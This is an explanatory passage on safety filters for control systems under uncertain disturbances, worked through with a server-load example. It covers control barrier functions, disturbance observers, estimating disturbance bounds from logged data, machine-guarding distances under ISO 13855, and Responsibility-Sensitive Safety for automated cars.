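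For more complicated systems, such a set is hard to write down. Freire and colleagues explain that one systematic method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, works only for systems with few state variables, and another, sum-of-squares optimisation, generally requires polynomial equations. Backup controllers avoid describing the whole set in advance. The designer supplies a simple emergency rule, here "cut r as fast as possible to −10 and hold it there", and a small backup set where this rule can keep the system indefinitely. At each moment, the filter simulates the emergency rule over a fixed horizon and treats the current state as safe if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in the backup set. While the system remains in such states, the filter always has a permitted action, because it can fall back on the emergency rule.

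Disturbances make the simulated path inaccurate, so the filter in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) requires that path to stay some distance from the edge. The distance depends on how far the real path could depart from the simulated one. The paper also assumes that the emergency rule keeps the system inside the backup set under the full disturbance. On the modified server, the agent must therefore be able to keep r at −10 for as long as the others add 10. If r could go no lower than −5, there would be no backup set, and the method would not apply.

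Freire and colleagues take a related approach with robust dynamic safety margins. They begin with a controller that already drives the system towards a chosen resting point, the reference v. The margin measures how close the system would come to breaking a constraint if v stayed fixed under the worst-case disturbance. The filter then chooses both the control and the movement of v. It has a solution as long as the margin is not negative, because it can keep v fixed and use the original controller.

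On the server, let that controller be u = −0.5(x − v). If the others add 10 units a minute, they can hold the load up to 20 units above v, so v can be at most 80. With the load at 100 and v at 80, the controller sheds 10 units a minute. The method checks the limit on the control together with the limit on the state, so an agent that can shed only 5 units a minute would have to keep the load within 10 units of v. The others can push the load higher than that, so no reference qualifies, and the method cannot make up for the shortfall in control.

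### Checks at fixed intervals

The filters so far react continuously, whereas most software looks at the load from time to time. Suppose that the agent checks every T minutes and can make a full correction at each check, meaning that it can bring the load to any level at once. Between two checks the others can add at most δT units. If the agent leaves that much room after every check, the load cannot pass the limit before the next one, and with any less room it could. The reserve is therefore

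δT = the fastest adverse change × the time to correction

With δ = 10 and a check every minute, this is 10 units. With a check every 15 seconds, it is 2.5.

The continuous filter's reserve has the same form, since δ/a = 10 × 2, and 1/a = 2 minutes is roughly how long the filter takes to respond. A larger a would reduce the reserve, but only if the agent also checked often enough. Suppose that it calculates its rate from u = a·h − δ at each check and keeps to it until the next. In the worst case, the room at the next check is

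h − (a·h − δ)T − δT = (1 − aT)h

This is never negative as long as aT ≤ 1. If the agent keeps a = 0.5 but checks only every three minutes, the filter fails. Starting from a load of 40, the agent adds 20 units a minute and the others add 10, so the load is 130 by the next check. The largest safe a is 1/T, which again gives a reserve δ/a of δT.

If work arrives at up to δ units a minute and the agent checks every T minutes, a delay of L minutes before a correction takes effect raises the required reserve from δT to δ(T + L). At 10 units a minute with a check every minute, an administrator who takes half an hour to approve each reduction raises the reserve to 310 units, more than three times what the machine can hold. Work that arrives all at once adds its full size to the reserve. Without the approval delay, if one 30-unit job may also arrive between checks, the agent needs 40 units of room.

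### Disturbance observers

The worst-case filter holds 20 units in reserve even when the others have been idle for hours. A disturbance observer reduces this by estimating what the others are doing now. The agent knows how much load it has added itself, so it can compare the load that its model predicts with the load it measures, and attribute the difference to the others. The estimate d̂ follows the real disturbance d at a speed set by a gain λ. If d changes at a rate of at most δ_v, van Wijk and colleagues show that after t minutes the estimation error is at most

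δ·e^(−λt) + (δ_v/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

The first term is the initial ignorance, which fades. The second is the lag behind a disturbance that keeps changing, and it remains.

Take λ = 2 per minute, and suppose that the others change their rate by at most 4 units a minute in each minute. The error limit starts at 10 units a minute, falls to about 3.1 after one minute and approaches 2. From then on, the filter can be

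u ≤ 0.5h − d̂ − 2

and the reserve is only 4 units, whether the others are idle or steadily adding 10. The last term is necessary. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function*, simulated a car that follows another, and an observer-based filter without an allowance for the estimation error failed to keep strictly to the required distance.

The worst-case filter requires only that |d| ≤ 10, but the observer also requires that d change gradually. If the others suddenly switch from removing 10 units a minute to adding 10, both rates are within δ, but the estimate lags and the load rises to about 102.3. The forces on a van on a hill may change gradually, but people start and stop work abruptly, and scheduled programs often start in the same minute.

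The observer also helps less the further ahead the filter looks. In the backup method, the filter has to hold the current estimate constant along the simulated path because it has no future measurements. With the numbers above, the load predicted from that estimate may be off by 12 units after two minutes, compared with 20 for a prediction that assumes idle users. After four minutes, either prediction may be off by 40 units.

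*Disturbance rejection control barrier functions* points out that unmatched disturbances make the assumption even harder to satisfy, because the filter may then need limits on higher derivatives of d. Its alternative uses only δ. On the modified server, the designer first requires r ≤ 0.5h − 10, which is the worst-case rule with r in place of the control. The designer then treats 0.5h − 10 − r as a new barrier function and applies the worst-case condition to it. The rate of change of this new function contains d but not the derivative of d, so the others may change their rate as abruptly as they like. In the paper's simulations of a car with randomly varying disturbances, this filter kept the minimum distance and the standard one did not. When the disturbances were smooth, an observer-based filter also kept the distance and was less conservative.

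### Safety without a known bound

Two papers from 2025 claim to guarantee safety without any knowledge of the disturbance bound. Both add a term to the barrier condition that grows to infinity as the state approaches the edge. In Wang and colleagues' version, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + β(1/h)

where β is another increasing function. However large the disturbance is, at some point close enough to the edge the new term exceeds it and pushes the state back. The theorem still requires the disturbance to have some limit, but the designer need not know what it is.

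On the server, choosing 20/h for the new term gives u ≤ 0.5h − 20/h. When the others are idle, this filter holds about 6.3 units in reserve, less than a third of what the worst-case filter holds back. The room settles at about 1.8 units when the others add 10 units a minute and at 0.2 when they add 100, but it never reaches zero. This improves on the worst-case filter if the agent's power to shed load is unlimited.

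But at each of those resting points the agent sheds exactly as much as the others add. Against 100 units a minute it has to shed 100, whatever the choice of β. An agent that can shed only 5 still cannot hold the limit against an inflow of 10, just as it couldn't under the worst-case filter. Wang and colleagues' definition places no limit on the control. Their car simulation limits it to a force worth about 2.9 metres per second squared of acceleration, and the filter kept the car at a safe distance. But the disturbance in that simulation never exceeds about 1.3 metres per second squared, so the control could always overcome it. A designer would need a disturbance bound to know in advance that the control in another system is strong enough.

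The filter also depends on continuous checks. Suppose the agent checks once a minute, the room is at its idle level of 6.3 units, and the others start adding 10 units a minute. At the next check the load is about 103.7. Because h is now negative, the term −20/h has changed sign, and the formula permits the agent to add 3.6 units a minute to an overloaded server. Both papers acknowledge that the condition has no meaning outside the safe set.

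Wang and colleagues suggest replacing 1/h with 1/(h + σ), where σ is a small positive constant, which keeps the term finite at the edge. For the guarantee to hold at the original limit, the term must exceed the largest disturbance there. On the server this means 20/σ > δ, so σ must be below 2 if the others add at most 10 units a minute, and below 1.33 if they add at most 15. According to the paper's appendix, this version therefore requires knowing the disturbance bound in advance.

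## Estimating a disturbance bound from records

With all of these filters, the designer still needs to know how strong the disturbance can be, so they have to find a value for δ. The obvious source is a log of what the other users have done so far.

The agent in the earlier example checks the load once a minute and leaves δ units of room. If it always fills the rest of the machine, the load passes 100 whenever the others add more than δ units between checks. The useful record is therefore how much they added in each past minute. The agent has to infer this amount, as a disturbance observer does, so any error in its model of the server also ends up in the record.

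### The largest value seen

An operator has a log of 300 minutes in which the largest inflow from the others is 8 units. If every minute, logged or later, had an independent 1% chance of exceeding 8 units, the probability of a log with no value above 8 would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. This holds even if the operator picks the bound after looking at the log, provided that it is the largest value there. In general, n independent observations without an exceedance rule out rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence.

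Engineers often add an allowance, and might raise δ from 8 to 10 here. The larger bound cannot make exceedances more frequent, but the operator cannot tell from the log how much rarer they become, and so can still claim only the 1%. If the danger comes from an occasional 30-unit job, raising δ to 10 does not reduce it, because the job exceeds both bounds.

With a longer log, the designer can use a high quantile instead, meaning a value that all but a small fraction of the records stay below. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, give a rule for choosing it. The designer picks a tolerated exceedance rate ε and a probability β of drawing an unrepresentative sample. Of the N records, k may then lie above the bound, where k is the largest number for which

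Σ C(N, i)·ε^i·(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k

For N = 300, ε = 1% and β = 5%, k is zero, so the bound is again the largest value. For 1,000 records k is 4, so the fifth-largest value supports the same claim as the largest of 300. The rule allows only four of the 1,000 records above the bound, rather than the ten that would make up 1%, because the sample may by chance contain unusually few large disturbances.

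Lin and colleagues apply the rule to the errors of a neural network that predicts how safe a four-legged robot's position is. With ten million simulated samples, they need a margin of 0.22 metres for an error rate of 10%, 0.49 metres for 1% and 0.99 metres for 0.1%, so each tenfold cut in the rate roughly doubles the margin. They chose 0.49 metres. Samples are easy to collect in simulation, but the server would need 19 years to log ten million minutes.

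### Covering the next value

Conformal prediction bounds the next value instead of the underlying rate. Suppose 99 past inflows and the next one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 100 values is equally likely. Then the next inflow is no larger than the 95th smallest past inflow with probability at least 95%.

The proof uses only the ranks of the values, so it needs no assumption about the shape of their distribution. Under exchangeability, the new value is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% probability of being among the lowest 95. In that case, at most 94 of the old values lie below it, and the 95th smallest old value covers it. Ties can only raise the probability of coverage. But 99 records cannot support a claim above 99%, however the operator uses them. A claim of 99.9% requires at least 999 records.

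The 95% is an average over all the logs the operator might have collected. If the values are independent and come from a continuous distribution, a particular log has about a 2.5% chance of giving a bound that covers less than 90% of later inflows. This averaging also explains why the largest of 99 records covers the next value with probability 99%, while the confidence argument above can rule out only exceedance rates over 3%. Both statements are correct, but the confidence statement is safer for an operator who will set δ once and keep it for months.

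### From one minute to many

If minutes are independent, a server that runs all day with an exceedance rate of 1% per minute is almost certain to have at least one exceedance. The chance reaches one half after 69 minutes and 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%, after 1,000 minutes (just under 17 hours).

To keep the chance of an exceedance over 1,000 minutes down to 5%, the rate must be no more than about 1 in 19,500 minutes. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 58,000 minutes, or 40 days, without an exceedance. At these two percentages, the clean record must be about 58 times as long as the period the claim covers, whatever its length, so a claim about the coming year needs about 58 years of records.

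Conformal prediction requires much less because it guarantees coverage only on average. The operator can treat each day as one observation and record its busiest minute. The largest of 19 such daily peaks then bounds every minute of the twentieth day with 95% probability. The minutes within a day may depend on each other in any way, but the days must be exchangeable, so an operator who knows that tomorrow is a Monday should compare it with other Mondays.

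Exceedances matter less for the continuous filter of the last section. Suppose it runs with δ = 10 while the others steadily add 4 units a minute, leaving 12 units of room. If they then switch to 12 units a minute and stay there, the load takes nearly three minutes to reach 100. The exceedance rate therefore overestimates how often that filter fails, at least if exceedances are brief.

### Extrapolating beyond the log

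Extreme-value theory offers a figure for surges larger than any in the log. It relies on a theorem from the 1970s. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold t approximately follow one family of curves:

P(d > t + y, given d > t) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible value. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is positive, the probability of large values falls much more slowly.

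Suppose the others add more than 5 units in 1% of minutes and σ is 1. The operator wants the level that their additions exceed in one minute in a million, or about once in two years.

| Shape ξ | Level exceeded in one minute in a million | Largest possible inflow |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0 | 14.2 | none |
| 0.2 | 31.5 | none |

A week's log contains about 100 minutes above the threshold. If these are independent, the standard error of the estimated ξ is about 0.1, so an estimate of zero from one week is compatible with all three rows. The operator may say what δ would be if the tail kept the fitted shape, but should report the whole range. A negative estimate implies a maximum, such as the 10 in the first row, but it does not establish the hard maximum that the theorems require, because the 10 comes from a curve fitted to ordinary weeks and nothing on the server enforces it.

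### Guarantees over a stated horizon

A disturbance with no largest value, such as the Gaussian one in the first section, will eventually exceed any finite reserve. If the others add more than 50 units in one minute out of every million, an agent that always leaves 50 units free has a 41% chance of an overrun within a year. Stochastic barrier functions therefore bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a stated number of steps.

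Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, prove a bound under three assumptions. The disturbances are independent draws from a single distribution, h never exceeds some maximum M, and the control satisfies the barrier condition on average:

average of h at the next step ≥ q·h now

where q is a constant between 0 and 1. In this simplest version of the theorem, the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most

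1 − (h(0)/M)·q^K

The full theorem also covers a constant shortfall in the condition and bounds the probability of an overrun larger than a chosen size, so it is a probabilistic counterpart of input-to-state safety.

The proof uses Ville's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and does not rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level. For example, a gambler who starts a fair game with 40 coins has at most a 40% chance of ever reaching 100.

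On the server, the load corresponds to the coins. With M = 100 and a starting load of 40, the bound on the probability of failure cannot fall below 40%, however quiet the other users are. The bound is this high because the theorem allows any noise distribution, including one that either empties the machine or fills it. In simulations of a pendulum and of a point mass in a square, the bound was also well above the observed frequency of failures.

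A year later, Cosner and colleagues obtained a sharper bound from two more facts about the disturbance. One is b, the most that h can fall below its expected value in a single step. The other is s, the standard deviation of h around that value. If the control keeps h from falling on average, the exit probability is at most

(v/(m + v))^(m+v)·e^m, with m = h(0)/b and v = K·s²/b²

Suppose the server has a load of 40, with b = 10 and s = 2, and the agent offsets the others' average inflow every minute (which it can do as long as there is load to remove). Over 100 minutes, the new bound on the chance of passing the limit is 4.2%, compared with 40% from Ville's inequality. A worst-case analysis would show only that the load might pass the limit in the seventh minute. If the noise is close to normal, the true chance is about 0.3%, well below even the new bound. Over 1,000 minutes, the new bound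 rises to 65%.

This bound doesn't require a maximum for h, and it remains valid if the distribution changes, as long as b and s still hold. But b is again a largest disturbance, so the operator still has to find a value for it, and a log supports that value no better than it supported δ.

The 2023 paper shows how a designer might estimate the noise in practice. Cosner and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot on a path 7 metres long and 1 metre wide, with h = 0.25 − y², where y is the distance from the centre line. Because h is curved, sideways noise that averages zero still lowers the average of h, by an amount equal to the noise's variance. Their filter subtracts an allowance for this loss. Over 50 trials for each controller, it produced fewer and smaller departures from the path than a standard filter.

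The noise estimate came from 15 minutes of the robot walking under a controller with no safety filter. It also included everything the simple model of the robot left out. Some of that model error probably depends on the robot's walking commands, so the data came from slightly different conditions than those in which the filter ran.

### Learning the disturbance set

Several recent methods let the controller learn the bound, or the whole set of possible disturbances, from data.

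Lin and colleagues re-estimate the bound while their robot walks. The robot compares its position after two seconds with the position a simple model predicted, and treats the difference as the effect of a disturbance that stayed constant over that time. It collects these estimates over the last two seconds, discards the most extreme fifth, and sets the bound at the mean plus two standard deviations. The bound can therefore grow within seconds on a slippery floor.

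On the server, discarding extreme readings would remove the important ones. Suppose ten readings of the others' inflow are 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2, 3, 3, 12 and 2 units. Dropping the highest and the lowest leaves a mean of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the bound, at two standard deviations above the mean, is about 4.2, even though the others recently added 12 units. An isolated extreme reading is often a sensor error on a robot, but on the server it may be a large job, which the reserve is meant to absorb.

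Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, start from a probability distribution over something unknown, such as the grip of a road, and update it with each measurement. The controller uses the distribution to calculate the chance of staying in the safe set over a stated horizon, and applies a barrier condition to that chance. If the required chance is 95%, the current chance is 97% and the constant in the condition is 0.5, the next action may lower the chance to no less than 96% on average. They prove that the average chance then never falls below 95%.

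That figure is only as reliable as the starting distribution. If the distribution assigns zero probability to black ice, no number of measurements will change that. People also specify the safe set and the tolerated risk, here through a language model that translates a driver's instructions into formulas.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) goes furthest in learning the disturbance set itself. A world model is a neural network that learns from recorded camera images and actions to predict the result of a robot's next action. Its internal state is a long list of numbers without physical units, so nobody can write down a limit for it as they could for a gust of wind.

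Seo and Bajcsy define a disturbance as a change to the network's prediction that makes the outcome worse. The altered prediction must stay close to the original, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and the state it leads to must resemble the training data. They set the thresholds for both conditions by conformal prediction, counting each run of the robot once, with its largest score, as with the daily peaks on the server. The robot then plans against the worst change the thresholds allow.

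The method was tested on a simulated car that either had its steering reversed at random or was pushed off course. The true set of unsafe states was known, so the errors could be counted. The calibration used 1,000 runs and a tolerated miss rate of 1%.

| Disturbance set | Reversed steering: safe states flagged | Reversed steering: unsafe states missed | Pushes: safe states flagged | Pushes: unsafe states missed |
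|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Closeness threshold halved | 1.1% | 13.6% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Closeness threshold doubled | 12.6% | 2.2% | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| No resemblance limit | 38.1% | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |

The size of the set matters, and calibration found a good size without guesswork. The method also reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13% on a real robot arm that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. Calibration for that task used 50 runs, which can support a claim of at most 98% probability about the next run.

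The designers still determine much of the set. They choose the miss rate, the two measures of plausibility, the examples of failure and the runs. In the egg experiment, the researchers created the disturbance by changing the spatula's surface with different kinds of tape. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that their method cannot find outcomes that the world model never learned to represent, and that the coverage guarantee may weaken as the search for bad outcomes moves away from the calibration data. The designer no longer has to specify a disturbance bound, but has to collect runs that contain every kind of disturbance that matters. This is a real gain in a laboratory, where researchers can vary the conditions at will, but a server operator cannot arrange for other users to produce a representative set of surges.

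### When records mislead

All these methods assume that the future resembles the log, and the log may be a biased sample of the past. If the logging program runs on the server, it stops when the server crashes, so the worst minutes are missing. A log of hourly averages also hides the worst minutes, because a 30-unit job adds only half a unit per minute to the average for its hour. Collecting more records of the same kind does not fix either problem.

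A change in the rules can make an accurate log useless for bounding future inflows. Suppose the largest recorded inflow was 8 units because a quota capped inflows at 8. Once the administrator lifts the quota, the 300 clean minutes are a record of behavior under a rule that no longer applies. New users have the same effect if their jobs are larger than anyone else's, and existing users may change their habits because of the agent. Conformal prediction fails under a steady upward trend, because if each inflow is larger than the one before, the next one always exceeds the 95th smallest of the previous 99.

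The operator can at least watch for such changes by continuing to count exceedances. If the true rate is 1%, the probability of five or more in 100 independent minutes is about 0.3%. Seeing that many is therefore good evidence that something has changed, but by then the load has already passed the limit at least five times.

Correlation over time reduces the amount of evidence in a log. If the others' activity comes in spells of about half an hour, 300 minutes amount to roughly ten independent observations, which, if all are clean, rule out only rates above 26% per half-hour. Long spells also do more damage. Under the continuous filter with δ = 10, the server can often absorb one minute at 15 units, but not half an hour.

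Correlation between users is harder to see in the log. Suppose that 100 users each have an independent 5% chance of submitting a one-unit job in any given minute. In a week's log, the busiest minute will probably show about 15 units, and the fitted tail will look harmless. If all 100 users have a deadline at noon the following Monday and submit a job in the same minute, the inflow is 100 units, even though the log already contains one-unit jobs from each of them.

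## Bounds on what people do

When the disturbance is a person on foot, the designer can rely on more than logged data, because the human body has a top speed. Factories use such speeds to decide how far a sensor must be from a dangerous machine. Rules for automated cars use similar numbers, although bounds based only on physical limits are too loose for practical driving.

### Walking speed and stopping time

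ISO 13855 is the international standard for placing light curtains, laser scanners and other devices that stop a machine when someone approaches. The device has to stand far enough away that the machine stops before the person arrives. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula for this distance in the current edition, which dates from November 2024:

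S = K·T + D + Z

K is the person's approach speed, which is 2,000 millimetres a second for hands and arms and 1,600 for walking. T is the time from detection until the machine is safe. D is how far a hand or arm can get past the sensor before the sensor reacts, and Z covers measurement errors and other features of the installation. If the faster value of K gives an S above 500 millimetres, the designer may use the slower one, but S must still be at least 500. The first term, KT, is the earlier rule δT with the person's speed as δ.

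DGUV's *3D-Schutzraum* (2026), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the example of a robot with a 3D sensor above it. The system takes 0.3 seconds to stop the robot, and a walking person covers 480 millimetres in that time. The guide adds 50 millimetres for error in the person's measured position, plus the size of the smallest object the sensor reliably detects. This size also determines D.

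| Smallest object detected | Walking, K·T | Reach past the sensor, D | Position error and object size, Z | Distance S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 480 mm | 388 mm | 105 mm | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 120 mm | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 250 mm | 1,580 mm |

The sensor in the first row detects an arm from the elbow up, so only a forearm and hand can pass undetected. The sensors in the other rows may miss a whole arm. Switching from the second row's sensor to the first's saves 477 millimetres, about as much as making the robot stop instantly would.

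People can move faster than the walking speed. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 4 metres a second covers 1.2 metres in the 0.3 seconds, which is more than the whole 973 millimetres. The bound therefore also depends on people not running near the robot, which an employer must ensure through training and supervision.

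ISO describes its speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". DGUV found that these speeds rest partly on very old studies, mostly of people who fed parts into machines such as presses. Its research institute then had 20 people work at a real turntable beside a virtual robot, and the results supported ISO's figure of 1,600 millimetres a second. But participants differed widely in how often they entered the protected zone. Cautious people kept extra distance, while others accepted some stops in exchange for shorter routes.

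A speed limit also helps only if the person has to pass the sensor. The previous edition allowed the lower edge of the protected zone to be 300 millimetres above the floor. When DGUV's institute tested this on 43 school students, 41 of them could crawl underneath. Only one could do so at 200 millimetres, which is now the maximum height unless a risk assessment shows that 300 is adequate.

The designer can reduce the distance by measuring the person's speed. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 236 millimetres for a robot arm that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in another 100, before allowances for reach and for the person's measured position. About 166 millimetres of this comes from assuming that the person walks at 1.6 metres a second, as the designer must if no sensor measures their speed. For someone standing still, the formula would give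 only 70 millimetres. But the person may start walking while the arm is stopping, so the measured speed needs an allowance for change, as a disturbance observer's estimate does.

### Reasonable driving

A car surrounded by other cars on a busy motorway cannot rule out a crash by any action of its own. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving-systems company Mobileye, note that the only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the car park. As an alternative, they propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty of care into formulas. RSS requires a car to allow for the worst that other drivers might reasonably do, rather than the worst they could do.

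The simplest rule sets the distance to the car in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as b_max. The rear car needs a response time ρ, during which it may even accelerate at a rate of up to a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the minimum distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

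or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are what the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which the rear car can also use.

Suppose that both cars travel at 25 metres a second (90 kilometres an hour), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The distance is then 25 + 1 + 91.1 − 39.1 = 78.1 metres. It depends heavily on the assumption about the driver in front:

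| Hardest braking assumed (m/s²) | Required distance |
|---|---|
| 6 | 65.0 m |
| 8 | 78.1 m |
| 10 | 85.9 m |
| no limit | 117.1 m |

With no limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

An RSS rule combines such a condition with a proper response, here braking at b_min or harder after the response time. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that no car could carry out the response if the rule allowed no time to react. If the front driver brakes no harder than b_max and the rear car always responds properly, the rear car never hits the front one. The proof has the same pattern as a proof of forward invariance. Before any crash, there must be a moment when the distance becomes too short, and a proper response starting at that moment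 prevents the crash.

If the front driver brakes at 10 when the rear car's following distance assumes 8, the proof fails. In the worst case, the rear car hits the front one at about 28 kilometres an hour. A crash is not certain, because the formula combines several unfavourable assumptions. If the rear car holds its speed during the one-second response time instead of accelerating, it stops about 6 metres short of the front car.

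RSS also defines who is responsible for a crash. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) formalizes this definition, under which a car is responsible if it failed to follow the policy at some point after the situation became dangerous. A rear car that responded properly is therefore not responsible when the front driver brakes harder than assumed. But passengers in either car may still be injured, and a court need not assign responsibility the same way. A lower b_max lets traffic flow more freely but leaves road users with the risk of braking harder than b_max. That is a good reason for regulators, rather than each manufacturer, to set the parameters, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose.

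A log of test drives could not replace assumptions about what people do. At an average of 30 miles an hour, testing a target of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and a change to the driving software would restart the count.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, extends this approach beyond any single model. It lists which behaviours of other road users the developer of an automated car has to bound in each of a set of common scenarios. These include the braking of a car ahead, the speed of a pedestrian crossing the road, and how quickly that pedestrian can change direction. Slides on the draft standard from IEEE (2022) define "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The definition gives no minimum rate, so someone still has to decide how rare a behaviour must be before a car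 may ignore it.

The standard leaves the values of the bounds to the developer. The slides identify only two precedents in regulation at the time. A German rule lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, and a United Nations rule counts a system's own braking above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. In 2024 IEEE added a recommended practice on how to find and check values. IEEE's working group states that neither document guarantees the safety of the whole system, and the standard does not cover errors in what the car perceives or predicts.

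Setting a bound on pedestrian speed requires judgment because measured speeds vary widely. The studies that IEEE collected include an average of 1.5 metres a second on a crosswalk, a maximum of 4.6 for people who crossed elsewhere, and a sprint at 12.4. If a car needs 2.5 seconds to stop, people moving at these speeds would cover 3.75, 11.5 and 31 metres in that time. A car designed for the sprinter's speed would have to be ready to stop for anyone within 31 metres of its path.

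### Bounds that depend on a belief

A single speed bound for everyone has to cover the fastest person an automated car might meet. The car can use a tighter bound for slower people if it works out what kind of person is in front of it. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, studies a belief-space safety filter, BeliefSF, which he and colleagues introduced in 2023. In his example, the car meets someone crossing the road who may be on foot or riding a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle. The filter uses a maximum speed, in the main direction of movement, of 2 metres a second for a pedestrian and 8 for a Segway rider.

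The car starts with a probability for each type and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation. The filter plans for every type whose probability is at least 0.2 and ignores the others. Once the probability of a Segway falls below 0.2, the assumed top speed drops from 8 to 2 metres a second. The filter also accounts for what the car will learn later. It evaluates each situation by both parties' positions and the car's current belief, so the car may proceed now if it will be able to identify the person's type in time to react.

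In a simplified version of the update, each type's observed speeds scatter around the middle of its range with a standard deviation of 2 metres a second. The middle is 0 for the pedestrian, who may go either way, and 4 for the rider. The car starts with a 50% probability for each type and measures the person moving at 1 metre a second. That speed is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely for a pedestrian as for a rider, so the probability of a Segway falls to 27%, and a second such observation lowers it to 12%. The filter now allows for at most 2 metres a second.

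If the person is a rider who has been going slowly, the filter's bound is wrong by up to 6 metres a second. One observation at full speed raises the probability that the person is on a Segway to about 98%, but by then the car may have entered a situation it cannot leave safely. Seeing someone move at exactly 2 metres a second gives no information about their type, because both types are equally likely to move at that speed. The filter then has to keep the wider bound, which delays the car but does not make it unsafe.

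Hu tested the filter in 1,000 simulated encounters with an opponent trained to cause failures. The baseline filter was trained by the same method but without beliefs, and it treated every action available to the opponent as possible at any time.

| Filter | Safe runs | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefSF | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| No beliefs | 77.7% | 37.6% |

The opponent learned to keep the car's belief close to undecided. Surprisingly, the filter with the wider bound also had more failures. An exact worst-case filter would never fail from a state inside its safe set, but both filters used neural networks to approximate that set, and the baseline's approximation was probably poorer. The comparison therefore shows that beliefs helped with these two trained filters, but it is weaker evidence about how an exact worst-case filter would perform.

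In a further test of 20,000 runs, the person acted outside the bound the car had inferred in 475 runs, and 338 of those (71%) ended in failure. The failure rate in the other 19,525 runs was about 0.5%. Hu's main contribution is to train a separate classifier that predicts from the starting situation whether the inference will hold. The car uses BeliefSF only when the classifier predicts that it will, and otherwise returns control to a driver or switches to a more cautious filter. This excludes about 4.7% of starting situations and raises the certified rate of safe runs from 97.3% to 99.2%. Of the 107 failures that remained in 20,000 new runs, 101 involved a wrong inference. Both certified rates hold only for encounters with the one simulated opponent Hu used.

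An operator could sort the server's users in the same way, into those who submit small jobs and those who submit large ones. This sorting would be less reliable than sorting pedestrians from Segway riders, who stay in their group while they cross the road. A user who has submitted one-unit jobs for a month can submit a 30-unit job in the next minute.

### Choices that are not movements

Purchases, messages, instructions, withdrawals and votes have no physical speed limit. A customer can order ten thousand items with the same click as one. Any bound on such choices has to come from the arrangements around them, which differ in what they can guarantee.

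A rule bounds behaviour only if something enforces it. The server's terms of use may forbid jobs above 5 units, but a 30-unit job still reaches the server unless the scheduler rejects it. As with RSS, the operator then knows who is at fault, but the server is still overloaded. A permission check in the scheduler gives a firmer bound because it does not depend on the user's intentions. It can still fail if it has a bug or an administrator grants an exception.

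Permissions are especially useful for instructions and messages, because counting these does not show what they can do. One instruction can delete a database, and one message that the server will close at noon can make a hundred people submit their work at once. A limit of ten messages an hour would not prevent either. The theorems require δ to bound the effect on h, so the designer has to work out what the most harmful permitted instruction would do.

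Spending caps limit an amount, and the period they cover matters. A cap of 600 units a month allows all 600 in the first minute. A more useful cap combines a steady rate r with a burst b, so that a user can add at most

b + r·t

units in any t minutes. If the agent checks the server every minute and one user has b = 30 and r = 5, it needs 35 units of room for that user. The formula resembles the machine-safety distance, where walking speed times stopping time takes the place of r·t and the length of an arm that of b. The difference is that the operator chooses r and b, while the makers of the robot have to accept people's legs and arms as they are.

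Delays give the controller time to prepare. If the agent can shed 5 units a minute and a user must announce a 30-unit job six minutes ahead, the agent can clear the space on an otherwise quiet server without holding any reserve. Banks require notice for withdrawals for a similar reason. The notice must cover the time the controller needs to respond, and it does not help if five users announce 30-unit jobs for the same minute, unless the operator may postpone some of them.

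Voting bounds each person's effect on the result, because each person has only one vote. A motion that leads by 60 votes to 40 keeps its majority even if any nine people change their minds. But all the votes take effect together when someone counts them, so a filter that responds gradually has nothing to respond to before the count.

### One person and a crowd

A robot needs the same separation distance for ten people as for one, because only the nearest person matters. RSS has a similar property, at least in the single-lane case. The car can calculate the acceleration that each other vehicle permits and take the smallest, so it never has to consider the vehicles together.

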